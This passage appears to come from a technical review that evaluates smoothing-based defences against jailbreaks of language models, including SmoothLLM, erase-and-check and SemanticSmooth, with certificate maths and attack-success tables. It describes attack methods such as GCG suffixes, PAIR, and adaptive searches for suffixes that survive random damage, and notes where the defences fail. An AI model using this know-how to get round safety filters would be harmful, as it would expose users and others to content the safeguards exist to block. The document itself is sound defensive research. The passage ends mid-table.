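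Confused answers may explain part of the gap. SmoothLLM damages the request as well as the suffix, and Robey and colleagues found that heavily damaged prompts often led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words. They counted this harmless reply as a jailbreak because it contained none of the refusal phrases they checked for. This miscounting is also why 20% damage sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than 5% with four or fewer copies.

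Another possibility is that the brittleness figures measure how well the whole defence works rather than what happens to single copies. Robey and colleagues write in their appendix that they produced the figures by running SmoothLLM with two to ten copies. If so, the chart is weaker evidence about how easily one suffix breaks.

The paper's headline chart also makes SmoothLLM look a little better than it is. For each attack and model, Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for N and q and plotted the best result, but a company has to choose its settings before it sees the attack. Some of the cases were also easy. The chart shows attack success rates below 1% for GCG suffixes carried over from Vicuna to five commercial models, but three of these, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, had answered fewer than 6% of the attacks without the defence.

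A fairer comparison fixes the settings in advance. For this Robey and colleagues used ten copies and 5% damage on JBB-Behaviors, a standard set of 100 harmful requests with ready-made attack prompts. They compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter and with a program that deletes any word not in the dictionary:

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
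| GCG | Deleting non-dictionary words | 10% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Deleting non-dictionary words | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM was no better against these GCG suffixes than the perplexity filter, which needs no extra answers from the target model. Even deleting non-dictionary words stopped most of the attacks. GCG suffixes are very easy to stop when nobody has adapted them to a defence, so a low score against them is little help in choosing a defence.

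The defences differ more clearly against PAIR. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, and by more on GPT-3.5, while nearly all of the perplexity filter's improvement was on GPT-3.5. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which proposes a later smoothing defence, describes SmoothLLM as effective against both gibberish and fluent attacks. That seems generous, since almost half of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna still got through.

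The choice of settings also affects the results against PAIR. In the headline chart, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. With the settings fixed in advance, the rate fell from 76% to 12%, a factor of about six.

It is unclear why changing a few letters should weaken a fluent prompt, since people and models can read through typing errors. Some of the drop in attack success may be unrelated to the changed letters. Many of the ready-made prompts had already succeeded once, and a model that varies its answers will sometimes refuse the same prompt on a second attempt. Resending the unaltered prompts for comparison would show how much of the drop comes from SmoothLLM.

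### When most of the answers are harmful

In its last step, SmoothLLM returns an answer that matches the majority vote, even when the judge has marked the majority of answers as harmful. Suppose an attack produces six harmful answers and four refusals from ten copies. The vote is 1, meaning jailbroken, so SmoothLLM discards the four refusals and shows the user one of the six answers the judge marked as harmful.

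This rule makes sense in randomised smoothing, where the labels might be "cat" and "dog" and the most common label is the best guess at the right one. In a jailbreak defence, one of the two labels means that the user should not see the answer. Robey (2024) kept the rule unchanged in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

Other programmers have implemented this rule, so it is not just a mistake in the notation. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm* (Floyed, 2024) implements SmoothLLM for a package of jailbreak defences. By default, it makes three copies of the prompt and damages 10% of each. It counts the votes and returns a random answer from the majority, even when the majority is harmful.

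That code also suggests a reason for the rule. It checks each answer against a list of 13 refusal phrases, the same list that Robey and colleagues used to score GCG on open models, and counts the answer as "jailbroken" if it contains none of them. Nearly every helpful answer therefore counts as a jailbreak, including a good answer about shade-tolerant vegetables.

With a judge like this, the vote measures whether the model mostly refuses or mostly complies, and returning a majority response is the only workable choice. If the program blocked every "jailbroken" majority, it would block almost every ordinary question. Returning a majority response is a mistake only when the judge can tell harmful answers from helpful ones, because the system could then refuse whenever the vote is 1.

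### What the copies add to the judge

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that SmoothLLM assumes access to a judge that recognises a successful jailbreak. A company with such a judge could use it as an output filter, letting the model answer the original prompt once and replacing the answer with a refusal if the judge finds it harmful.

With a perfect judge, the filter is better than SmoothLLM in every way. It blocks every harmful answer, whereas SmoothLLM with the same judge would still show the user one whenever the attack won the vote. The model also writes one answer instead of N, and harmless prompts reach it unaltered. Under the SmoothLLM paper's definition of attack success, a filter that used the paper's own judge would reduce every attack's success rate to 0%.

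The effect of a judge's errors depends on the attack. Llama Guard, which Robey and colleagues used to judge PAIR in their main experiments, missed 47% of jailbreaks in the comparison by Chao and colleagues. Against a GCG attack, an output filter with that error rate would let through nearly half of the harmful answers. SmoothLLM would do much better, because its random alterations make the model refuse most copies, usually leaving few harmful answers for the judge to catch.

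Suppose a fluent attack gets a harmful answer from all ten copies, and the judge fails to flag about half of those answers. If it flags six or more, the vote is 1 and the user sees one of the flagged answers. Otherwise, the vote is 0 and the user sees one that the judge missed. The user gets a harmful answer either way, whereas the output filter would have stopped about half of these attacks with the same judge and only one answer per prompt instead of ten.

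So the protection comes from the random changes to the prompt, and the judge mainly helps to choose among the answers. SmoothLLM does have one advantage over an output filter, in that it can use a crude judge. A list of refusal phrases takes almost no computation to check and is enough for SmoothLLM's vote, but as an output filter it would block everything except refusals. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* notes that most related defences need a second language model to judge answers or paraphrase prompts, which adds computation and gives the defender another model to protect.

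Robey and colleagues did not compare SmoothLLM with an output filter, the comparison that matters most to anyone who already has a reasonable harm classifier. It would also be worth testing a combined system that has the model answer damaged copies and refuses if the vote is 1. The damage would stop most gibberish attacks, and the judge might stop fluent ones.

### Answering the original prompt

Randomly altering prompts makes the model's answers to ordinary requests worse, so Robey and colleagues tried a variant, TiltedSmoothLLM, that uses the altered copies only for the vote. They raised the threshold γ to (N−1)/N and, when the vote was 0, returned the model's answer to the original prompt.

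They report excellent results. On a test of how well models follow instructions, the variant matched the undefended model at every level of damage. It was also about as safe as the normal version:

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| GCG | TiltedSmoothLLM | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |
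| PAIR | TiltedSmoothLLM | 43% | 2% | 10% | 25% |

The GCG results can't be right if the variant worked as described. With ten copies the threshold is 0.9, so the vote is 1 only when all ten answers are harmful. On a GCG prompt, the random changes break the suffix, the model refuses most copies, and the vote is 0. The system then sends the model the original prompt with its suffix intact, so the attack should succeed about as often as it does with no defence. On Vicuna that is 58%, but the table lists 0%.

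Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this. If the model refuses every damaged copy of a GCG prompt, a judge of harm marks all ten answers 0, just as it does for ten answers to a question about vegetables. The votes are identical, so the system can't use them to decide which original prompt to answer and which to refuse.

A judge of refusals could separate them. The published numbers would make sense if the experiment had used a phrase list and reversed the rule, answering the original prompt only when none of the ten copies led to a refusal and refusing otherwise. The threshold of (N−1)/N fits that reading exactly. But this is a guess, and Robey repeated the published description of the variant in his thesis. Anyone who builds the variant from that description should expect very little protection against GCG.

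### Attacking a stand-in

All the results so far come from attacks on an undefended model. Robey and colleagues agree that the proper test is an attack on the defended model, and they tried to run GCG that way. GCG needs a gradient, which SmoothLLM doesn't have because the random choice of characters and the yes-or-no vote both break the chain of calculations that a gradient follows. Robey and colleagues state this as a proposition and conclude that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM adaptively.

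Robey and colleagues first considered averaging the gradient over many altered copies of the prompt, much as Athalye and colleagues had done for image classifiers. This failed because changing characters changes the number of tokens in a copy, so the gradients for different copies have different dimensions and can't be added together.

They then built a stand-in for SmoothLLM that does have a gradient. It replaces random tokens in the suffix, which keeps the length fixed, and leaves the request alone. GCG searched for the suffix S that minimised the average loss over N damaged versions:

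minimise over S: (1/N) × [L(G, Z₁) + … + L(G, Z_N)]

Here G is the harmful request, Z₁ to Z_N are copies of the suffix with q% of their tokens replaced at random, and L is low when the model starts to comply. A suffix that does well on this measure has to keep working when some of its tokens change. Robey and colleagues tested the suffixes that GCG found using this measure against the real SmoothLLM with ten copies, and these suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

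The experiment was sensible, and many proposers of defences don't attempt as much. But the stand-in differs from SmoothLLM in three ways that probably matter. If q was 10% in both, the stand-in replaced two of the 20 tokens in the suffix, while SmoothLLM's character changes would disturb seven or eight, so the attacker was in effect training for much lighter damage than it would face. The stand-in also replaced tokens with random ones, whereas changing a letter breaks a token into fragments of itself. Finally, the stand-in left the request intact, while SmoothLLM alters it too, which changes what the model reads even if the suffix survives.

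The result also has at least two possible explanations, neither of which rules out robust suffixes. GCG may have found suffixes that beat the stand-in but didn't transfer to SmoothLLM, in which case an attack using a closer stand-in might succeed. Or it may have failed to beat even the stand-in, because searching for one suffix that works under many random changes is harder than the usual search and might need more steps or a better optimiser. Robey and colleagues report how the suffixes did against SmoothLLM but not against the stand-in, so it's impossible to tell which happened.

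A failed attack shows only that a defence withstood that attack at that level of effort, not that it can't be broken. The proposition about missing gradients also doesn't apply to attacks such as PAIR, which don't use gradients.

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Robey and colleagues said that SmoothLLM set the state of the art against four attacks. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they say only that it "offers improved robustness" against those attacks. They still describe it as resistant to adaptive GCG attacks.

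## What SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee covers

Robey and colleagues provide a certificate for SmoothLLM, a formula for the probability that the defence stops an attack if certain assumptions hold. For a typical GCG prompt, this probability can exceed 99%. The guarantee depends almost entirely on one assumption about how changing some of a suffix's characters affects the attack.

### How many changes break a suffix

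Take a harmful request G and a suffix S that together jailbreak the model. Let S′ be a copy of the suffix with some of its characters replaced. Robey and colleagues call S k-unstable if

J(M(G + S′)) = 0 exactly when S′ differs from S in at least k places

where M is the target model and J the judge. If a suffix is 5-unstable, replacing any five of its characters makes the attack fail, and replacing any four leaves it working.

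"Exactly when" therefore means both that k changes always break the attack, which overstates the defence's strength, and that fewer than k never do, which understates it. Neither is realistic, since a single change in the right place might ruin a suffix and a dozen in the wrong places might not. Robey and colleagues describe the assumption as a simplification, and they introduced it to help choose the number of copies and how much to alter each one.

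### From one altered copy to the vote

The certificate first works out α, the chance that a single altered copy gets a harmless answer. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM picks r positions at random to swap, where r is q% of m, rounded down. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that exactly i of the chosen positions fall in the suffix is

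P(i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, r − i) / C(m, r)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of holding i hearts in a hand of r cards.

A swapped character occasionally stays the same, because the program draws the replacement at random from 100 characters and may draw the original. Let D(i) be the chance that at least k of i swapped characters really change. Then

α = P(k) × D(k) + P(k+1) × D(k+1) + … + P(u) × D(u)

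where u is the smaller of r and m_S.

The June 2024 text of the SmoothLLM paper has C(r, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs, both in this formula and in the lemma behind it. For example, if a prompt has four characters, two of them in the suffix, and the program picks one position, that position should fall in the suffix half the time. The correct formula gives 2/4, but the printed one gives 1/4. For the average Llama 2 prompt, the printed probabilities add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. The mistake probably affects only the text, because the paper's charts show high levels of protection that the printed formula couldn't produce. Kumarappan and Mehrotra print the correct form.

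The second step is the vote. SmoothLLM counts a prompt as safe if at least half of the N copies get harmless answers. The program alters each copy independently, so the number of harmless answers follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

Protection = the sum of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ for every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

For the average GCG prompt on Llama 2, m is 168 and m_S about 95, so r is 16 at 10% damage. With ten copies, the formulas give:

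| k | α, 10% swaps | Protection, 10% swaps | Protection, 5% swaps | Protection, 10% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | about 100% | about 100% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.991 | about 100% | 62% | 82% |
| 8 | 0.780 | 99.0% | about 0% | 79% |

Against the 8-unstable suffix, a single perturbed copy of the prompt fails to stop the attack 22% of the time, but the majority vote fails only 1% of the time.

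The certificate also depends sharply on the damage rate. At 5%, the program swaps only eight characters, so it breaks the suffix in this example only if all eight fall in the suffix and change. That happens less than 1% of the time, so the certified protection drops from 99% to almost nothing. But with ten copies and 5% damage, SmoothLLM stopped nearly all the ready-made GCG attacks on Vicuna, so those suffixes were presumably more fragile than this one.

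The last column uses a separate formula for patches. Patches miss the suffix so often that the certified protection is only 86%, even when the suffix is very fragile.

The proof also has a gap. K-instability is defined for changes to the suffix with the request left intact, but SmoothLLM damages the request too, and the derivation treats this as having no effect. The extra damage probably helps the defence overall, since a garbled request is harder to answer, but it could also make a harmful request harder for the model to recognise as harmful.

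### Voting favours whichever side is ahead

The binomial step works for any kind of prompt, including a fluent one with no suffix, as long as α is known. This is what it gives for three values of α:

| Chance that one copy is harmless (α) | Protection, 2 copies | Protection, 10 copies | Protection, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 3% | 0.3% |

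The middle row stays above 50% only because SmoothLLM counts a tie as safe. With ten copies, the vote protects better than a single altered copy when α is above about 0.42, and worse when α is below that.

Adding copies of a prompt doesn't protect against every attack. If an attack survives in most of the damaged copies, the only remedy is to raise α, the probability that damaging a copy stops the attack. That usually means damaging prompts more heavily, which also makes ordinary answers worse.

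### Testing the assumption

The SmoothLLM paper's own results are hard to reconcile with k-instability. With two copies of each prompt and a contiguous patch of 10% of the characters replaced in each copy, 39.8% of the GCG attacks on Vicuna succeeded. The average Vicuna prompt had 179 characters, 106 of them in the suffix, so a patch replaces 17 characters and can start in 163 places. In 90 of those places, it lies wholly inside the suffix. If the suffixes were k-unstable for any k up to 16, each copy would fail at least about 55% of the time, and both would succeed at most about 20% of the time, half the measured rate. This check is rough because it uses average lengths, and the judge also counted some confused replies as jailbreaks, but these two problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

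In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra reported a direct test. They ran GCG and PAIR on 500 harmful requests against 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, altered different numbers of characters, and measured how often the attacks still worked. Under k-instability, the success rate should fall to zero once enough characters have changed. Instead it fell quickly at first and then levelled off. They fitted a curve to each combination of model, attack and type of damage:

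success rate after i changes = a × e^(−bi) + c

For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, a was 0.292, b was 0.376 and c was 0.013.

Their explanation is that a suffix relies on a few critical characters. If each change has an independent chance p of hitting one, the chance that all i changes miss is (1 − p)ⁱ, which decays exponentially. A b of 0.376 corresponds to a p of about 31%. For patches, b was only 0.112, which gives a p of about 11% per character, perhaps because neighbouring characters often belong to the same token, so several of a patch's changes fall on one token.

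The constant c is a floor that further damage to the suffix doesn't lower. A few suffixes that still work after heavy damage would produce such a floor, as would a judge that sometimes mistakes a harmless answer for a jailbreak. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say the floor depends partly on how the judge handles each model's answers.

They report that the curves fit well everywhere, but the swap and patch curves for GCG on Llama 2 give success rates of 31% and 21% where no characters have changed. These rates should be equal, because the prompts there are identical.

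PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, as expected of an attack that depends on the prompt's meaning. Kumarappan and Mehrotra refer to PAIR's "suffixes", but a PAIR prompt has no separate suffix, so it isn't clear which characters they altered.

### Allowing some attacks to survive

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the old assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, among altered copies in which at least k suffix characters change, at most a share ε still jailbreak the model. The bound on α becomes

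α ≥ (1 − ε) × [P(k) + P(k+1) + … + P(u)]

and the vote works as before. (This version ignores the small chance that a swapped character stays the same, which makes little difference.)

They illustrate it with a company that wants at least 95% protection against GCG on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 0.05. The company first uses the fitted curve to find how many changes bring the success rate down to 5%:

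0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ 5.49

It therefore sets k to 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix, swapping 10% of the characters means 24 swaps, and at least six of them fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time. Multiplying that probability by 0.95 gives an α of at least 0.929.

One altered copy therefore falls just short of the target. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that ten copies are typically enough, but their formula already gives 99.5% with two copies, and 99.998% with ten.

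The company would find it harder to meet its target with patches. After ten changes the fitted success rate is still 9.7%, so Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest an ε of 0.10 for that case. The patch curve never falls below 4.3%, so no number of changes would achieve an ε of 0.04.

They call the original assumption "overly conservative", but it makes SmoothLLM look stronger than it is, whereas a conservative assumption would make it look weaker. The original assumption is that every attack fails after k changes, so the calculation leaves out any attack that survives them. Take the 8-unstable suffix from the first table, and suppose that 5% of the copies with eight or more changes still work. Then α falls from 0.780 to 0.741, and the share of attacks that win the vote rises from the original certificate's 1.0% to 2.3%.

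"Conservative" does fit the other half of the definition, which says that fewer than k changes never break a suffix. The basic form of the new bound keeps that claim. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also give a tighter version that uses the fitted curve to account for the chance that fewer than k changes break the suffix, but in the company's case this affects only about 2% of copies.

The estimate of ε has a more serious problem. ε is defined by how often altered copies of a single suffix succeed, but the fitted curve gives the average success rate over many suffixes. An average of 5% could mean that each suffix succeeds on 5% of its altered copies, in which case voting removes nearly all the danger. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives every alteration and the rest always fail. Voting does nothing against the suffixes that survive, so about 5% of attacks would get through, rather than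 the 0.002% given by the certificate. Measuring the success rate separately for each suffix would distinguish these cases.

### A guarantee for known attacks only

Even with a perfect estimate of ε, both certificates describe only suffixes the defender already has, because someone has to run the attack, damage the resulting suffixes and measure k and ε. Neither theorem limits how large k or ε could be for an undiscovered suffix. An attacker who searches for prompts that tolerate damage is in effect searching for a high k or a high ε. If k is larger than the number of characters SmoothLLM alters, the original certificate offers no protection.

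Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge part of this. They assume that the attacker can't see SmoothLLM's random choices or adjust the suffix in response to them, and they recommend that users of the method refit the curve for the attacks they expect. Refitting keeps the certificate up to date with known attacks, but an attacker can still use a new one before the curve is refitted.

Randomised smoothing for images has a guarantee of a different kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, considered a classifier f and its smoothed version g, which uses Gaussian noise to label an image x. Suppose f gives the top label to the noisy copies with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same label to every image within a distance R of x, where

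R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R is about 0.64.

The proof needs no assumption about f. If an attacker moves the image slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new images largely overlap, so the share of copies with each label can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which possible classifier would lose the top label fastest as the image moves, and R is the distance at which that classifier would switch labels. The guarantee therefore covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within R.

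The randomized smoothing guarantee has a small chance of error because the defender has to estimate p_A and p_B by sampling. The certified radius is also usually small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each.

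Robey and colleagues say that SmoothLLM and Cohen and colleagues' method aren't directly comparable, noting that one generates text while the other classifies images and that they use different kinds of noise. They don't list the difference that matters most for the guarantee, which is that Cohen and colleagues measure how the classifier behaves around the clean image and prove something about every nearby image, while the SmoothLLM certificate relies on an assumption about how the model behaves around the attacker's finished prompt.

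The image guarantee covers small changes, and it is hard to carry over to jailbreaks because a GCG attack typically more than doubles the length of the request. A comparable certificate would have to start from the clean request and cover every suffix up to some length. Defences that delete parts of the prompt try to provide something closer to this.

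## Smoothing by rewriting, deletion or embedding noise

SmoothLLM's random characters make ordinary prompts harder to read, and its certificate covers only attacks the defender already has. Other defences also test many versions of a prompt, but they delete tokens, mask them, have a model rewrite the prompt, or add noise to the token embeddings.

### Deleting tokens until only the request is left

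Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts harmful or safe. To guard against adversarial suffixes, the program runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, up to d tokens, and runs the filter on each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version, rather than taking a majority vote.

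The certificate follows almost immediately. Suppose an attacker adds a suffix S of at most d tokens to a clean request G. One of the shortened versions removes exactly the suffix and leaves G, so if the filter flags G, erase-and-check has to flag G + S, whatever S contains. Over any set of harmful requests,

share of attacked requests that erase-and-check flags ≥ share of clean requests that the filter flags

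The defender can therefore work out the certificate by running the filter on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, and a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, flagged all 120 in a test set. The certified detection rates are therefore also 92% and 100%. The filter needs this protection because GCG reduced the detection rate of DistilBERT alone from 100% to zero with a 12-token suffix.

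Unlike SmoothLLM's certificate, this one starts from the clean request and covers suffixes that nobody has found yet. It holds if the attacker adds at most d tokens to a request the filter recognises and makes no other changes, whereas SmoothLLM's depends on attacks being fragile.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Here is how it grows for a prompt of n tokens, with an example where n is 50 and d is 20:

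| Where the added tokens are | What the program deletes | Growth | Checks in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to d tokens | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every unbroken run of up to d tokens | n × d | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every set of up to d tokens | nᵈ | About 114 trillion |

With k separate blocks, the number grows as (nd)ᵏ. It is independent of the prompt's length only in the suffix version. For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues tested at most six deletions with DistilBERT, and six already took 28 seconds per prompt.

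Every extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The actual mistakes overlapped much more, and about 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and DistilBERT's training included shortened prompts from the same source. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports a far worse result on a different set of instructions, where erase-and-check cut Vicuna-13B's score from 46.8% to 22.9%.

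Kumar and colleagues also built faster versions without a certificate. One, RandEC, checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. With a 30% sample, it flagged over 90% of GCG attacks. For a 20-token suffix, the sample would include the exact clean request only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged versions with part of the suffix still attached. However, the attack had targeted the filter alone, and a suffix optimised to work after partial deletion might evade detection much more often.

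The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that reword the request, such as PAIR. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check on 100 fluent jailbreaks and six newer open models. They predicted that deleting more of the prompt wouldn't help, because these prompts have no suffix to remove. The average attack success rate was 13.33% without the defence and 13.16% with it, whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

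The prediction is sound, but some of the audit's numbers don't fit how erase-and-check works. DeepSeek-R1 refused every jailbreak with no defence but answered 11% of them with erase-and-check, which only rejects prompts and so can't turn a refusal into an answer. The audit also reports 91 successful jailbreaks in tests where every shortened version was unsafe, and erase-and-check should have rejected all of those. Either the implementation or the scoring differs from the published algorithm.

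### Hiding tokens at random

Random masking also uses a vote, and is closer to randomised smoothing for images. It makes many copies of the input, replacing each token with a blank with probability β, and runs a harm detector on each copy. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derived the guarantee this gives if an attacker changes d tokens.

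With probability βᵈ, the blanks hide every changed token, and the detector then reads exactly what it would have read without the attack. In the worst case, the detector is fooled on all the other copies. If it flags a share p of masked copies of the clean request, the share it flags under attack is at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

Suppose p is 0.95 and the system needs half the copies flagged. If β is 0.5, the guarantee fails after a single changed token, because 0.95 − 0.5 is 0.45, which is less than half. If β is 0.9, the guarantee holds for up to five changed tokens, but the detector has to recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its words.

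Replacing tokens with random ones gives a certificate at least as strong as masking them does. Using random replacement, Chen and colleagues certified a GPT-4o detector against changes to an average of 2.02 tokens anywhere in the request, and a Llama-3-8B detector against changes to an average of 6.41 tokens within a padded region at the end. A standard GCG suffix has about 20 tokens. These guarantees require no assumption about how the detector behaves around an attack, but they cover much smaller attacks than erase-and-check does.

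Chen and colleagues also attacked several defences by running a search through the whole defended system, with full knowledge of how it worked. On 50 AdvBench requests and three models, the four defences without a random step produced almost no refusals. Models still refused 80% to 88% of the time with random masking, 82% to 86% with random token replacement, and 62% to 68% with SmoothLLM.

They warn against taking the high refusal rate as real robustness. Twenty tokens are enough to change the meaning of a request in plain words, so working attacks very probably exist, and the randomness may just stop the search from finding them. The true robustness lies somewhere in the wide gap between the tiny certificate and the high refusal rate.

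### Rewriting every copy

SemanticSmooth, the defence that Ji and colleagues proposed, replaces random damage with rewriting. The target model itself makes the copies, using one of seven instructions:

| Transformation | What might happen to "Which vegetables grow well in a shady garden?" |
|---|---|
| Correct the spelling | No change |
| Put verbs in the past tense | "Which vegetables grew well in a shady garden?" |
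| Use synonyms | "Which crops thrive in a shaded garden?" |
| Translate | The same question in French |
| Summarise | "Best vegetables for shade?" |
| Paraphrase | "What vegetables can I plant where there is little sun?" |
| Reformat | The question laid out in markdown, with headings or bullet points |

The model answers each copy, and GPT-3.5-turbo judges whether each answer is a refusal. As in SmoothLLM, the user sees an answer chosen at random from the majority.

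The simplest version picks transformations at random. The better one trains a small network, called a policy, to read the prompt and give each transformation a probability. Training maximises

average over attacks of (−J) + average over ordinary prompts of C

where J is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, and C is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. The training set had 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 ordinary instructions, all separate from the test prompts.

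These are the results on Vicuna-13B, with 50 harmful requests per attack. AutoDAN here is a genetic algorithm that refines hand-written jailbreaks, not the attack of the same name in the section on paraphrasing. The last two columns measure usefulness. InstructionFollow checks whether answers obey specific constraints, and AlpacaEval records how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers to those of an older model.

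| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| Summarising every copy | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

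The policy version is the best compromise in this table. It stopped more PAIR and AutoDAN attacks than SmoothLLM and lost only two or three points of usefulness, except on Llama 2, where the InstructionFollow score fell from 44.7% to 31.1%.

Most of the gain in usefulness comes from matching the rewrite to the prompt. The policy favoured summarising and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for ordinary prompts, so it is in effect an attack detector that sets how heavily to rewrite. If an attacker disguised a jailbreak as an ordinary prompt, the policy could apply only a light rewrite, and correcting the spelling alone let 52% of PAIR attacks through.

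SemanticSmooth relies on rewriting to remove whatever makes an attack work while preserving what an ordinary user wants. This is plausible when the attack uses an invented story, which a summary can drop. In the paper's own example, however, the summary of a PAIR prompt drops most of the fictional setting but keeps the instruction on how to begin the reply.

Paraphrasing doesn't always delete a gibberish suffix. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it dropped the suffix in only 17 and turned it into readable instructions in the other 83, often asking for a particular format or for computer code. GPT-3.5-turbo had usually dropped such suffixes in the earlier paraphrasing test, so the choice of rewriting model matters. Paraphrasing still held GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 12%, which suggests that the readable versions were mostly weak jailbreaks.

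Ji and colleagues also let PAIR and AutoDAN attack the defended system directly:

| Defence, on Vicuna-13B | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 48% | 56% |
| Erase-and-check | 28% | 60% |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 34% | 42% |

The undefended rates differ from those in the replay test, so the fairest comparison is the share of successful attacks each defence removed. SemanticSmooth removed 80% of replayed PAIR attacks but 55% of adaptive ones, and for AutoDAN its share fell from 74% to 53%. Erase-and-check removed 98% of replayed AutoDAN attacks but only a third of adaptive ones. None of these attacks deliberately targeted the policy or the rewriting instructions.

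The 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues found no benefit from SemanticSmooth against fluent jailbreaks. Four of the six models refused every prompt even without the defence, so the evidence comes from the other two. With the defence, jailbreak success rates rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite 4.1. Both increases could be chance, given 100 undefended tests and 200 defended ones per model. The audit's listed settings include seven rewritten copies and a vote but no trained policy, so it probably tested something closer to the weaker version of SemanticSmooth. The rates had room to rise because some prompts had failed without the defence, whereas Ji and colleagues' replay test on Vicuna used only prompts that had already succeeded.

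Self-denoised smoothing, a related defence in the audit, masks 30% of the prompt, asks the model to fill in the blanks, and takes a vote over seven copies. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 28% on Granite but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues suggest that a model asked to complete a role-play prompt will tend to restore the role-play. This would explain the rise on Phi-4 better than the fall on Granite.

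### Damaging the prompt and then repairing it

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* combines SmoothLLM with SemanticSmooth. It damages characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven transformations. If the model refuses at least half the repaired copies, the user gets one of the refusals. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt. Because the vote counts refusals, the model never answers an original GCG prompt whose repaired copies fail to jailbreak it, which avoids the problem in the published description of TiltedSmoothLLM.

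On Vicuna-7B, the version with a trained policy reduced GCG's success rate from 95.2% to zero and PAIR's from 98% to 20%. The InstructionFollow score fell only from 38.1% to 36.7%. Damaging the input without repairing it let 7.2% of GCG attacks through.

The paper also ran PAIR against each defended system:

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% |
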